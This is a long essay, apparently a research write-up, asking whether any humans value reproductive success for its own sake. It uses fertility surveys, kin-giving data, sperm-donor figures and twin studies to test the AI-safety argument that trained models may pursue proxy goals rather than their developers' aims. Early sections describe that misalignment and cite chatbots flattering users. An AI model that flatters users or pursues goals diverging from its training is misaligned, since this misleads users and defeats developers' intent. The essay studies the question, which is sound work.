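# Which people come to value reproductive success for its own sake, and what predicts it

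## The evolution argument, and what would count as valuing reproductive success

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread or die out depending on how many descendants their bearers leave. It shaped the human body and much of human psychology, yet few people set out to leave as many descendants as they can. People use contraception, take vows of celibacy, adopt unrelated children and delay having their own to pursue a career. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Against Nature*, went through such cases and called the theory that the brain maximizes the spread of its genes "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, observed that most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they know they could have, because they see that some couples of ordinary means around them have very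 large families.

A minority of people seem to care more about leaving descendants. Some men father hundreds of children by donating sperm, some rich men have dozens through surrogates, and some families and religious communities treat descent as a central purpose of life. Do any of these people value reproductive success (the number of surviving offspring, or of later descendants, that a person leaves) for its own sake? The question also matters in AI safety, where several writers treat humans' indifference to spreading their genes as evidence about what goals a trained AI may develop.

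### The argument, and the premise at risk

The evolution argument compares two optimizers, natural selection and the training of an AI model. An optimizer is a process that selects or shapes an agent, and its criterion is what it selects for.

1. Natural selection shaped human minds, and its criterion throughout was the spread of genes.
2. Human minds do not have the spread of genes as their goal. They have proxies, such as a taste for sugar, sexual desire, ambition for status and love of one's children, which went with the criterion in the past.
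3. Once intelligence and technology gave people new options, the proxies and the criterion came apart.
4. Training an AI model resembles natural selection in the relevant way: it keeps whatever inner machinery scores well and cannot simply install a chosen goal.
5. So a trained AI may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it for, and the difference may show only when the AI has new options of its own.

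The first three premises come from evolutionary psychology. Eliezer Yudkowsky took the title of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of that field. They argue that selection cannot tailor behaviour to an individual organism in a particular situation, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reasoning at greater length. Yudkowsky's main example is the taste bud. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat, which were scarce, left more descendants than those who did not. People still have that liking now that ice cream exists, and indulging it can reduce their chances of reproducing. He also compares adaptations to a screwdriver, which has no label stating its designer's purpose and will not reshape itself to fit a different screw. Someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they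 were starving.

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why selection did not build people who value reproductive success for its own sake, given that such people would have had no use for condoms. Animal brains could not work out that fat eaten in autumn leads to mating in spring, so selection attached rewards to immediate experiences, such as the taste of fat. When brains capable of long-range planning appeared, planning how to get the existing rewards was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one abstract goal. Nor did anyone have an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky grants that a creature could, in principle, eat, love and explore purely because these things lead to reproduction.

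Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the argument to AI in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He separated two claims. The first, which he hoped nobody would dispute, is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. The second, stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares and Yudkowsky built the comparison into their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, starts with squirrels, which hoard nuts without knowing that hoarding spreads their genes, and perhaps without any idea of winter. It argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step towards a better score, likewise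 reinforces whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour. Its example is chatbots that flatter their users, apparently from something closer to an impulse than to a judgement that praise would help. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrased the core premise even more broadly, as the claim that knowing what process produced a mind is little help in predicting what that mind will want in a new setting.

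Critics attack several of these steps, and *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes even the idea that selection has a constant criterion. A person who really did aim to spread their genes would threaten premise 2 in particular. How badly depends on how strongly one states the premise, since a single clear case refutes a universal version. Pinker came close to the universal version, on which no human being or animal strives to spread its genes, but then had to exempt a fertility doctor, the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel Prize winners and "other weirdos".

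The argument about AI requires less than that. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* states the argument's conclusion as "alignment doesn't happen by default", which is compatible with a few exceptions among eight billion people. A pattern in the exceptions could count against the weaker premise. If people regularly came to value reproductive success once they had the concept, the money and the technology, premise 2 would describe a lack of opportunity rather than a lasting feature of minds produced by natural selection. But if even a man with hundreds of children turned out to want gratitude, sex or admiration instead, the premise would be stronger.

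### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

The criterion in premise 1 is inclusive fitness, and having children is only part of it. Inclusive fitness is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through its relatives' offspring, which count for less the more distant the relative. William Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964 to help explain social traits, including behaviour in which one animal helps another to its own disadvantage. Hannah Rubin's *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024) explains the calculation, which starts with the offspring an animal has, subtracts those it owes to help from others, and adds the offspring it causes others to have, multiplied by its relatedness to them.

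Hamilton's rule says when selection favours helping:

rB > C

Here B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, C is the number the helper forgoes, and r is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is 1/2 for a child or a full sibling, 1/4 for a niece or nephew and 1/8 for a first cousin. It measures the sharing of only those gene variants that differ within the population. The common statement that a child "carries half of one's genes" is good enough for arithmetic, but Yudkowsky notes that even chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of human genes. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In both cases the gain, weighted by relatedness, exactly equals the loss (2 × 1/2 = 1 and 8 × 1/8 = 1).

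Suppose a woman gives up having one child to help her sister raise more. With r at 1/2 and C at 1, selection favours the sacrifice only if the sister gains more than two extra children. Counting the woman's relatedness to the children themselves gives the same answer, since two nieces at 1/4 each match one child at 1/2. If she helped a first cousin instead, the cousin would have to gain more than eight.

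A man who has 200 children through sperm donation has a total of 200 × 1/2 = 100, while a man who rears two children has a total of 2 × 1/2 = 1. An uncle would have to help his siblings have 400 additional children to match the donor. This comparison assumes that all the children are equally likely to have children themselves. Even if a father's care doubled the number of grandchildren he got from each child, the donor's total would still be 50 times as large, and other people would have raised his children. Ordinary fatherhood is therefore a poor use of time for a man who aims at inclusive fitness and can donate.

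Symons, following the biologist Alan Grafen, points out that Darwinian fitness is strictly the average number of offspring produced by animals of a given design, not the number that one individual happens to have. A man with 200 children has enormous reproductive success, but that alone does not show that he has some trait that evolved to produce such success, or that he wanted the children.

### Four things that "valuing reproduction" can mean

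Symons's essay is about this mistake. He distinguishes an adaptation, which is a trait that past selection built for some function, from adaptiveness, which is whether a behaviour increases reproduction now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive today. Conversely, people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably have more children than people who do not, but nobody concludes that they do it for the sake of descendants. Symons makes the same point about the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamö men who had killed had more offspring than other men of their age, but this correlation does not show what those men were trying to achieve.

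Behaving in ways that raise fitness is therefore the weakest of four things called "valuing reproductive success", and it need not involve any thought of children. The second is wanting children. Even this desire may have played a smaller part in human evolution than it seems to. Econlib (2010) quotes the journalist Robert Wright's view that selection made people love sex, and then love the resulting children, without giving them an overwhelming conscious desire for children beforehand. People who want children usually want particular relationships, and two or three children may satisfy them completely.

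Wanting many descendants is different again, because the number of descendants or the length of the line matters, and it requires no knowledge of genetics. James Payor, commenting under Soares's post, disputed the claim that ancestral humans lacked the relevant concept. He thought they did have a sense of the multitude of their descendants or the power of their family, and that he valued some of this himself. If he is right, people could value something close to the criterion long before anyone knew about genes.

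The last and narrowest way to value reproductive success is to want one's genes copied. Someone who wanted this would not count a descendant with none of their DNA as a descendant, and would count a niece as half a child. Soares tested for this by asking whether parents fundamentally care that their children have genomes. He expected that parents whose children were going to move to silicon would not protest that this destroyed almost everything of value. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, replied that the criterion is ambiguous here, because the history of selection fits "copy these genomes" and "copy these patterns of information, in whatever material" equally well.

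For premise 2, explicitly valuing the criterion means having it as a goal that one can think about and plan for, and wanting it for its own sake. The pure case is wanting one's genes copied. Wanting children, however strongly, does not count. Wanting many descendants is close enough to count as valuing reproductive success, but not inclusive fitness, because it gives no weight to nieces and cousins.

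Symons would have doubted that the pure case can exist. He cites Cosmides and Tooby for the view that no mind could be a general maximizer of fitness, and compares such a mind to a chess program that contains only the rule "win". The comparison works well against the idea that selection could have given us the goal without the know-how. It is weaker against the idea that a modern adult, who already has the know-how and can read a biology book, could adopt the goal late, so Yudkowsky's view that the pure case is "possible in principle" looks safer here.

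### Soares's offers and Tekofsky's retraction

Soares uses a series of imagined offers to argue that people are not fitness maximizers. In one, a surgeon proposes to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same evolutionary job better, by cold calculation. The surgeon would also correct for any loss of attractiveness to mates. Soares would refuse. In the most extreme version, the person dies now, and an entity made of the same atoms spends its existence spreading the person's genes as effectively as those atoms can. A real maximizer would find this close to the best offer imaginable, but almost everyone finds it abhorrent. Soares adds that he would gladly die and be replaced by something that pursued his considered values, so his refusal is not just a reluctance to die.

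Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed in the comments. She said she knew people, most of them women, who based every major life decision on how it would affect the number and quality of their offspring. If such people were rare, she thought, it was because contraception had separated sex from having children too recently for selection to respond. She predicted that in a few generations the people alive would be descended from those who had wanted children regardless. Another commenter accepted the forecast but noted that it implies such people are a small minority now, so humans today mostly do not maximize fitness.

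Tekofsky then wrote an essay defending the claim that some humans are fitness maximizers, and reworked Soares's offers. She argued that the surgery had frightened people, so she replaced it with pills, one of which would make a person crave exactly the foods the body needs. In another offer, a genie provides a perfect mate who would die if ever exposed to fine art, and she expected most single people to accept. One reader replied that the food pill sounded excellent for losing weight and living longer, and that having more children had not come to mind at all. This reply seriously weakens her argument, because anyone who likes being healthy will take the pill, so taking it is no evidence of caring about fitness. Soares's offers do test for this, because they make a person choose between fitness and everything else they value. Tekofsky turned down the last of them, calling herself a mediocre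 optimizer. She added that if those who accepted got even ten children each, their descendants would soon fill the world. As a critic observed, that is a claim about what selection does to populations, and it gives no example of a person who has the goal.

Her most interesting evidence was her own first pregnancy, when she began to experience herself as part of an organism that spans generations. The shift was so disorienting that denying any drive towards fitness seemed plainly wrong to her. The critic answered that someone who aimed at inclusive fitness would have felt this way before she was pregnant. She would already have cared in the same way about her cousins, at about an eighth of the strength, and about their children at a sixteenth, so pregnancy would not have introduced the feeling. What she described looks more like a mother's love for her child. Selection produced that love because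 it spread genes, but its object is the child, not the genes. This seems decisive against the claim to value inclusive fitness. It has less force against someone who values only her own line of descent, since that value doesn't require caring about cousins and she might well discover it on becoming a mother.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about what "maximizer" means. Tekofsky had used it for an agent that makes its best attempt with the abilities it has, so a person who saw the best move but was too frightened to make it could still qualify. Others took the term to require achieving the highest possible number. One participant imagined a man with an IQ of 100 whom a mutation has made care only about reproduction. He seduces a new woman every night until someone tells him that donating to sperm clinics would produce far more babies, and he immediately gives up sex and starts donating.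 His earlier strategy was poor, but he cared only about reproducing, so it seems wrong to deny that he was a maximizer. Similarly, a chess program that exists only to win is still a maximizer when a stronger program beats it. Another suggestion was that an open-ended, inventive search for ways to increase something marks an optimizer more than any single choice of the best option.

Trying is the better standard for premise 2, which concerns what people want, not how clever they are. Tekofsky nonetheless marked her essay as deprecated and said she no longer endorsed its title or its point. She said she had combined an everyday notion of optimizing with an inner feeling of doing it, and credited the replies and *Thou Art Godshatter* with changing her mind. Nobody in the exchange investigated the people she said she knew. Alex Flint, another commenter, pointed out that people who mistakenly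 decide that they ultimately value money can, over a lifetime, reshape their behaviour until it is nearly true. This complicates any such investigation, because someone who sincerely claims to live for their descendants might be wrong at first and partly right later.

### Five tests

The exchange leaves behind several ways of telling a person who wants reproductive success from one who wants something that usually comes with it.

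1. Does the person take the cheapest route to more offspring? Sperm banks pay their donors, so for a healthy man the cheapest route costs less than nothing, and hardly any men take it. Martin Randall, in the comments on Soares's post, put acceptance rates at 1 to 10 per cent, so a man without donor children may have applied and failed. A man who never enquired has no such excuse. For women, Ben Pace suggested that removing eggs and paying surrogates could bring many of them 50 to 100 children. Tekofsky answered that the law and public hostility would make this far more costly than it sounds, and that the children might suffer for it too. The fair comparison is with the routes actually open to the person.

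2. Does the person keep searching for new routes? Plenty of people accept a chance of another child when it presents itself. Very few spend their evenings devising chances, and the exchange turned up no sign that even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm had spent money on surrogates as well.

3. Does the person give up other pleasures for offspring? Comfort, career and sex are the obvious ones. Rob Bensinger proposed a harsher version, in which the sacrifice falls on the children. Since wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, a maximizer ought at least to be tempted by the idea of raising a great many poor children with few options. Parents who recoil from the thought care about their children's happiness as well as their number.

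4. Does the person weigh relatives by relatedness? A brother's child by sperm donation should count for half as much as a child of one's own, which makes persuading a brother to donate an excellent use of an afternoon. Thomas Kwa named this among the strategies that women who want children do not pursue. A founder of a dynasty who cares only for his own line fails here, and the failure shows that he values descendants and not genes.

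5. Does the person go on without a stopping point? A couple who want six children and stop at six wanted a family of six. For a maximizer no number is enough, and the only reason to stop is that one more child would cost more offspring than it added.

The last test demands more than valuing something for its own sake. People value friendship for its own sake without trying to have as many friends as possible, and a person could value having descendants the same way, as one good among several. Someone who passes the first three tests but stops at thirty children may still be an exception to premise 2. It is easier to make the opposite error, counting someone who doesn't value descendants for their own sake, because a man may have children without limit out of vanity or compulsion, just as the reader who wanted the food pill would have taken it to get a smaller waist. Telling these motives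 apart requires a situation in which satisfying the other motive would mean having fewer descendants.

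## Ordinary parents since contraception

Before contraception, two people who desired each other and loved their babies could have eight children without ever having wanted eight. Now nearly every couple who can get contraception can have sex without having children, so the number of children they choose is some evidence of how much they want descendants.

Most people choose to have about two children. In Population Connection's survey *Fertility Intentions and Outcomes* (2025), American adults most often wanted two. About one in five wanted three, and fewer than one in ten had four or more. Population Connection, once called Zero Population Growth, is an advocacy group and not neutral about family size, but other figures agree. *The New Demography of American Motherhood* (Livingston and Cohn, 2010), a Pew Research Center report, found that Americans had most often named two as the ideal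 since the 1970s. Among mothers in their early forties in 2006, 43 per cent had two children and 4 per cent had five or more. According to a Pew analysis reported by Catholic News Agency (2025), Americans aged 20 to 39 planned to have 2.3 children on average in 2012 but 1.8 in 2023, which is below the 2.1 or so that a population needs to replace itself.

Some parents wish they had more children. Population Connection asked parents how many children they would choose to have if they could go back to before they had any. Of these parents, 44 per cent chose the number they already had, 39 per cent chose more and 17 per cent chose fewer. But their most common choice was two. One mother of five said in a focus group that two would have been a lot easier, because she was saving for each child's college education.

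### Why people say they have children

In a 2009 Pew survey, 87 per cent of parents cited the joy of having children as a reason for having their first child. Parents could give more than one answer, and 47 per cent said there wasn't a reason and "it just happened". The market-research magazine Quirk's adds that the sample was 1,003 adults, not all of them parents, and that 35 per cent of the parents called "it just happened" a very important reason. Many first births may still have resulted more from sex than from a plan to have children, even half a century after American regulators approved the pill.

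In a OnePoll survey of young adults who wanted children, 76 per cent said they wanted the joy and love of raising a child, 51 per cent wanted to fulfil a sense of purpose, and 26 per cent wanted support and companionship in old age. Some gave more than one reason. A "sense of purpose" could include a wish to continue one's line, but it doesn't have to.

People who never had children come a little closer to mentioning lineage. Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed childless Americans aged 50 and over, and younger ones who thought they were unlikely to have children. In the older group, Deseret News (2024) reported, about a third worried about having enough money and just over a quarter about who would care for them. Just over one in ten frequently worried about who would carry on their values and traditions. An adopted child or a pupil could do that, so these people may not have been thinking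 about genes. In the younger group, NewsNation reported, 57 per cent said they did not want children and 44 per cent said they wanted to focus on other things.

Lineage matters more in some other countries. In the 1970s an international group of researchers began the Value of Children studies, which compared parents' reasons for having children in the United States, Turkey, South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines and elsewhere. Parents in cities and in richer countries tended to emphasize love, company and fun, while poor rural parents more often mentioned children's work and support in old age. Continuing the family name mattered most in places that trace descent through sons, such as South Korea and Taiwan. Couples who keep having children until they have a boy, and then stop, are trying to continue the name. This concern with descent matches inclusive fitness poorly, because a daughter's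 child carries as many of its grandparents' genes as a son's child does.

Many people want a child who is genetically theirs. Saskia Hendriks and colleagues reported in 2017 that nearly all the infertile men and women they questioned at Belgian clinics preferred a genetically related child to an unrelated one. Patients at fertility clinics are unrepresentative, since many people who feel differently have already adopted or given up. But even if everyone shared the preference, one or two children could satisfy it, because it concerns which child a person raises, not how many copies of their genes exist.

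### Reminders of death

People may not recognise that they want descendants, or may be embarrassed to tell a pollster. Some psychologists have studied this wish indirectly, through the fear of death. According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing that they will die by attaching themselves to something that will outlast them, such as a nation, a religion or a body of work. In 2005 Arnaud Wisman and Jamie Goldenberg tested whether children can serve the same purpose. They had some participants think about their own death and others think about something else, then asked how many children they wanted. Men who had thought about death wanted more children than the other men did. Women showed such an increase only after reading an article that described motherhood as compatible with a career.

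Immo Fritsche and colleagues found a similar effect in Germany in 2007. But 21 laboratories in a later project, Many Labs 4, found no effect when they tried to reproduce one of the wider theory's best-known results, that reminders of death make people defend their country more strongly against criticism. The project did not measure the wish for children, but it reminded people of death in much the same way, so the fertility results need a large replication before anyone relies on them.

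If the effect is real, it shows that some people, especially men, want children partly to leave something behind, which is closer to valuing descendants than wanting the joy of raising a child is. But another child adds just as much to a person's fitness whether or not they have been thinking about death. If the wish for children grows with the fear of death, people more likely want to survive in some form than to have reproductive success itself, and a book or a building with their name on it might serve instead. Fifty anonymous donor children who may never learn a man's name also seem unlikely to comfort him more than one child who remembers him.

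### Fewer children, more descendants?

Having a small family could maximize fitness, because offspring count only if they survive and reproduce, and parents with fewer children can give more to each. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, makes the general point that a "Darwinian demon" reproducing at the greatest possible rate would not succeed in the real world. If two well-educated children produce more grandchildren than five neglected ones, parents who stop at two might be pursuing fitness, or at least behaving as if they were.

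The trade-off between having more children and those children's later success was probably real for much of history. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finnish families in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern health care. They found evidence that when women bore more children, those children were less successful later. Whether parents in rich countries still face this trade-off is a separate question. An extra child would leave them with fewer grandchildren only if there were a large drop in the average number of children their children have. For example, a couple with two children who each have two of their own has four grandchildren. If the couple had a third child, they would have fewer than four grandchildren only if their three children averaged fewer than 4/3 children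 each, a drop of more than a third.

Hillard Kaplan and colleagues looked for this effect in 1995 by comparing the number of children and grandchildren of about 7,000 men interviewed in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, as the defence requires, but the men with the most children still had the most grandchildren.

The Albuquerque data ended at grandchildren, so defenders of the idea could reply that inherited wealth takes several generations to increase the number of descendants. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They began with all the live births at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and excluded the few people they could not trace or who had emigrated for good. They used Swedish registers to link the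 remaining 13,672 people to their parents and to every registered descendant born by the end of 2009. By then, almost all of the cohort's grandchildren and many great-grandchildren had been born.

To combine the generations, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness as

F = r₁v₁ + r₂v₂ + r₃v₃ + …

with one term for every living descendant. Here v is the number of further children the descendant could expect to have, given their age, sex and existing children, and r is the descendant's relatedness to the original person (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and so on). A grandson who can expect two more children adds 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, while a daughter of 60 adds nothing, because her contribution now lies in her own children. The sum leaves out nieces and cousins, so it measures only fitness through direct descent.

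People from small families did well in school and at work. Those from families of seven or more children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two, and they were much less likely to enter university. The benefit of a small family was largest where the parents already had high social positions. It lasted for generations but faded. Parents' family size accounted for 2 per cent of the differences in education among their children and 0.3 per cent among their great-grandchildren.

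None of this success led to more descendants. People in the cohort had 1.7 children on average, and their estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number they had, even in the largest families and whatever their parents' social class. The number of children alone accounted for 71 per cent of the differences in long-term fitness. The economist Jason Collins, discussing the result in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, pointed out that investment in the quality of children raises fitness only if it eventually leads to more children. In Uppsala it had not done so after about ninety years.

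This kind of correlation can mislead, because parents who have many children may be healthier or richer than parents who have few. If the best number of children were two for some couples and six for others, larger families would have more grandchildren even if every couple had its best number. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) describe this problem in studies of birth spacing among foraging women, where healthier women can have children more often and also lose fewer of them. Goodman and colleagues could separate the cohort by parents' class but not by everything that makes a large family easy to raise, and they note that their data come from one part of one rich country. Still, if two children is the best number for a couple, a third would have to do the kind of damage in the arithmetic above. It's difficult to say what would cause that damage in a country where almost every child survives and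 the state pays for school. Those who think small families maximize fitness now need to identify it, and it doesn't appear in the New Mexico or Swedish data.

### What parents are doing instead

*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) proposes an explanation that doesn't assume people have a goal of leaving descendants. For most of human history people lived by hunting and gathering, which takes years to learn. Parents who recognized when extra training would help, and provided it, had more surviving children. The number of children they had depended mostly on the mother's body. Food was the only wealth, and well-fed women conceived again sooner after each birth, so successful families had more children without aiming for a particular number.

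Money broke this connection. A salary does not make a woman ovulate more often, and parents can put almost unlimited amounts of it into each child. Kaplan and colleagues use a simple relation:

number of children = parents' total spending on children ÷ average spending per child

If a family can afford to spend 100 units on children and spends 25 on each, it has four. If it becomes three times richer but now thinks each child needs 150 units of schooling and housing, it has two. In modern economies pay depends heavily on education, so parents' inherited readiness to invest where skill is rewarded keeps raising spending per child. Low child mortality adds to the cost, because parents can expect every child to live long enough to need the whole investment. This readiness to invest does not depend on whether the extra schooling will lead to more grandchildren.

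Kaplan and colleagues also explain why people have, on average, fewer children than the small number they want. Those who spend longer studying or looking for a suitable partner start late, and some can no longer conceive. Reliable birth control also reduces the number of families with more children than they wanted. People who miss their target therefore mostly have too few children, which fits Population Connection's finding that 39 per cent of parents wanted more children than they had, while only 17 per cent wanted fewer.

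Parents may have preferred having fewer children with better prospects long before there were schools and salaries. Kaplan and Lancaster cite suggestive evidence from herding societies, where men can pass on wealth in livestock. Some of these men appear to marry fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child will inherit more. This may have been the first time that humans regularly had fewer descendants than they could have had. If so, people were giving up descendants for social standing thousands of years before modern contraception.

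In most social species, high-ranking males father more young. Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, noted that status and fertility are uncorrelated in the most economically advanced populations. He asked Canadian men about their sexual partners and how often they had sex, then estimated how many conceptions would have followed without contraception. By this estimate, high-status men would have had considerably more conceptions. They still behaved in ways that would once have given them large families. They evidently did not mind that they had no such families, since a man who did mind could have stopped using contraception.

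### Giving money to relatives

People favour close relatives over distant ones, as a fitness maximizer would. In *Evolutionary Influences on Assistance to Kin* (2023), the sociologist Andrew Cherlin tested how closely this preference follows Hamilton's rule. He used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed a national sample of American families and their descendants since 1968. Between 1985 and 2019, interviewers repeatedly asked whether the household had given money in the previous year to support anyone living elsewhere and, if so, whom. These answers concerned real transfers of money, whereas earlier research had mostly asked students what they would do in imaginary situations.

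About a third of the people in the sample, or their partners, had at some time given money to a child living elsewhere, and 18 per cent to a parent. Fewer had given to siblings, fewer still to nieces and nephews, and the fewest to cousins. Cherlin thought the contrast between nieces and cousins was the most telling. Sociologists could easily explain help to siblings by a shared childhood, but he knew of no social theory that predicted more help for nieces than for cousins, as Hamilton's rule does.

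The order is more striking because people tend to have more cousins than nieces and nephews, and more nieces and nephews than siblings. The table uses Cherlin's illustration of a population in which women average two children but the number varies by chance.

| Relatives | Relatedness | People who ever gave | Expected number of such relatives | Givers per expected relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
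| Siblings | 1/2 | 2,907 | 2 | about 1,450 |
| Nieces and nephews | 1/4 | 836 | 4 | about 210 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | 320 | 8 | 40 |

Relatedness falls in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, but the figures in the last column fall in a ratio of roughly 36 to 5 to 1. They are crude, because the interviewers did not record amounts and Cherlin could not tell who had living cousins. The survey's categories also include in-laws, and its sibling category includes some half-siblings and step-siblings. Even so, people seem to neglect their cousins far more than relatedness alone would justify. Cherlin suggests that social norms may favour siblings in particular.

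He defends an evolutionary account in which people may favour genetic relatives without being aware of that motive, and he does not claim that the givers were thinking about genes. Either of two feelings that serve as proxies for relatedness would produce most of the pattern: love for the people one grew up with, or affection for a sister that extends to her children, whom one sees more often than cousins.

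Gifts to parents are harder to reconcile with a goal of spreading genes. A parent is as closely related as a child, but money won't help a 75-year-old widow have more children, so B in Hamilton's rule is close to zero. She might pass the money on or look after grandchildren, but giving it to a 25-year-old niece who is deciding whether she can afford a baby would usually spread more of the giver's genes. Yet people in the sample gave to parents far more often than to nieces and nephews, which gratitude and duty easily explain.

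People can also be drawn to genetic relatives with whom they share no history. Cherlin cites a study by Rosanna Hertz and Margaret Nelson of 212 American parents and 154 of their donor-conceived children, who had looked for other families that had used the same donor. For these children, relatedness itself was the reason to make contact. This comes closer to caring about genes than helping a brother does, but the families wanted kin they could know, and meeting a half-sibling does not increase the number of half-siblings.

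### Is contraception selecting for a wish for children?

Shoshannah Tekofsky predicts that people will eventually descend from those who wanted children regardless. Her prediction rests on a sound principle. Now that sexual desire no longer guarantees births, any inherited trait that still leads to them has gained an advantage.

Suppose half the couples in a population have one child and half have three, for an average of two. The three-child couples produce three quarters of the next generation, so the average child grows up in a family with 2.5 children (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 3). If children carry over a fifth of their family's difference from the average into the size of their own families, the next generation will have 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.1 children per couple. The increase repeats in each generation for as long as families differ in size and children resemble their parents.

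Twin studies can test whether people resemble their parents in number of children for genetic reasons. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. If identical twins have more similar numbers of children than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute. Hans-Peter Kohler, Joseph Rodgers and Kaare Christensen found such a contribution among Danish twins in 1999, though its size varied with sex and historical period. Cherlin cites later work by Kohler and colleagues in which genetic influence was greater in more recent generations. One explanation is that differences in what people want have more effect when custom no longer dictates how many children a couple has.

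Twin studies can also test whether genes that lead people to have more children have drawbacks in later generations. *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced* (Yirka, 2014) describes a University of Queensland study of twins born between 1915 and 1929 and their offspring. The researchers found a genetic link between the number of children people had and the number their children had. This agrees with the Uppsala result and makes the number of children a reasonable measure of selection.

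The effects of particular genes are small. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common genetic variants account for about a tenth of the differences in how many children women have. In 2016 Nicola Barban and colleagues searched the genome for variants linked to number of children or age at first birth and found twelve locations, which together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences. In the Uppsala cohort, people whose parents had seven or more children went on to have only 0.05 of a standard deviation more children than people whose parents had one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But most of that cohort had completed their families before the pill was widely available, so the link between parents' and children's family sizes may be stronger today.

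Collins extended these ideas with Lionel Page in a 2019 population projection. The United Nations assumes that fertility in countries where it has already fallen will settle around a long-run level. Collins and Page instead used a model in which children partly inherit their parents' fertility. In their projection, birth rates in rich countries recover as the descendants of large families become more numerous, and the world's population grows larger than the UN expected.

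Two replies accept that fertility runs in families but dispute what will follow from it. In 2014, Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled family size as part of a way of life that people learn from their parents and others. In their model, resemblance between generations pushes fertility up, but low fertility can persist if new ways of life with few children keep appearing and people from large families adopt them. The other reply is that this kind of selection works only if the same traits keep leading to large families, which they have not done over the past two centuries. For example, a taste for farm life might have led to many children in 1850 and very few in 2020.

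Samuel Arenberg and colleagues showed in 2022 that transmission from parents to children is not enough to make a population grow in the long run. If one group averages 1.8 children per couple and another 1.2, and all children follow their parents' habits, the first group becomes almost the whole population while both groups shrink. If a group averages four children per couple but 60 per cent of them adopt the majority's habits, each couple leaves only 1.6 children who continue the group's way of life. The growth of high-fertility religious communities therefore depends critically on the share of children who stay. This is only a limited objection to Tekofsky's prediction, because a trait can become more common in a shrinking population. But the heritability of fertility does not by itself imply a coming baby boom.

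It is also unclear which traits are being selected, since a birth counts the same whatever caused it. An inherited fondness for babies could spread, but so could carelessness with contraception. Pew found that 47 per cent of parents said their first child "just happened", which suggests that carelessness may be a serious possibility. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that genetic variants associated with more education had slowly become rarer in Iceland, because people who carried them had fewer children and had them later. Such a change could continue for centuries without people wanting children any more than their grandparents did.

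A stronger wish for children is much more likely to spread than an explicit desire for reproductive success. Strengthening an existing pleasure is a smaller change than installing an abstract goal, as Yudkowsky argued about ancestral brains, and no known inherited difference makes people adopt this particular goal. The wish for children is also easily strong enough to produce large families. A couple who have six children because they love babies will have more than almost everyone they know, and selection favors them just as much as a couple who have six in order to spread their genes.

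A man who wanted above all to spread his genes might have 200 children through sperm donation while the baby-lovers had six, but most of his children probably would not share his goal. If a single gene had given him that goal, about 100 of them would inherit the gene, and it would spread extremely fast. However, the genetic studies suggest that reproductive behaviour depends on very many variants with small effects. Each child would receive a random half of his variants and half from a mother who probably did not share his ambition, so most of the children would be much closer to average. They would also grow up in other people's homes, without whatever experiences or ideas had made him want 200 children.

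## Sperm donors with hundreds of children

A few men have had 200 children through sperm donation, and some claim many more. Donation separates having genetic children from almost everything else that people enjoy about parenthood. A donor does not raise the children, may never meet them, and doesn't need to have sex with anyone, so donating offers little to a man who wants family life. But it lets a man who wants descendants have a great many with very little effort.

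People who argue about whether humans care about fitness often use sperm donation as the test. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human brains have served evolution's criterion very well. One commenter on the essay replied that the match would be much closer if men paid their life savings to donate sperm. Another called diligent donors noteworthy exceptions and pointed out that rich people buy yachts when they could be paying for offspring.

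### How few men donate

In 2013, British clinics used 387 new sperm donors from the United Kingdom and imported sperm from another 178. The country had more than ten million men of suitable age. *The Morality of Sperm Donation*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern on whether donation is a worthwhile form of eugenics, quotes these official donor figures. Canada, where paying donors was illegal, imported 80 to 95 per cent of its donor sperm at around that time.

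American sperm banks turn away most applicants, often because of low sperm counts. In 2001 the California Cryobank, which also required a college education and a height of at least 5 feet 9 inches, accepted only 3 to 5 per cent. Gwern guesses that a random American applicant has at most a 10 per cent chance of acceptance and that an accepted donor has about ten children:

0.1 × 10 = 1 expected child

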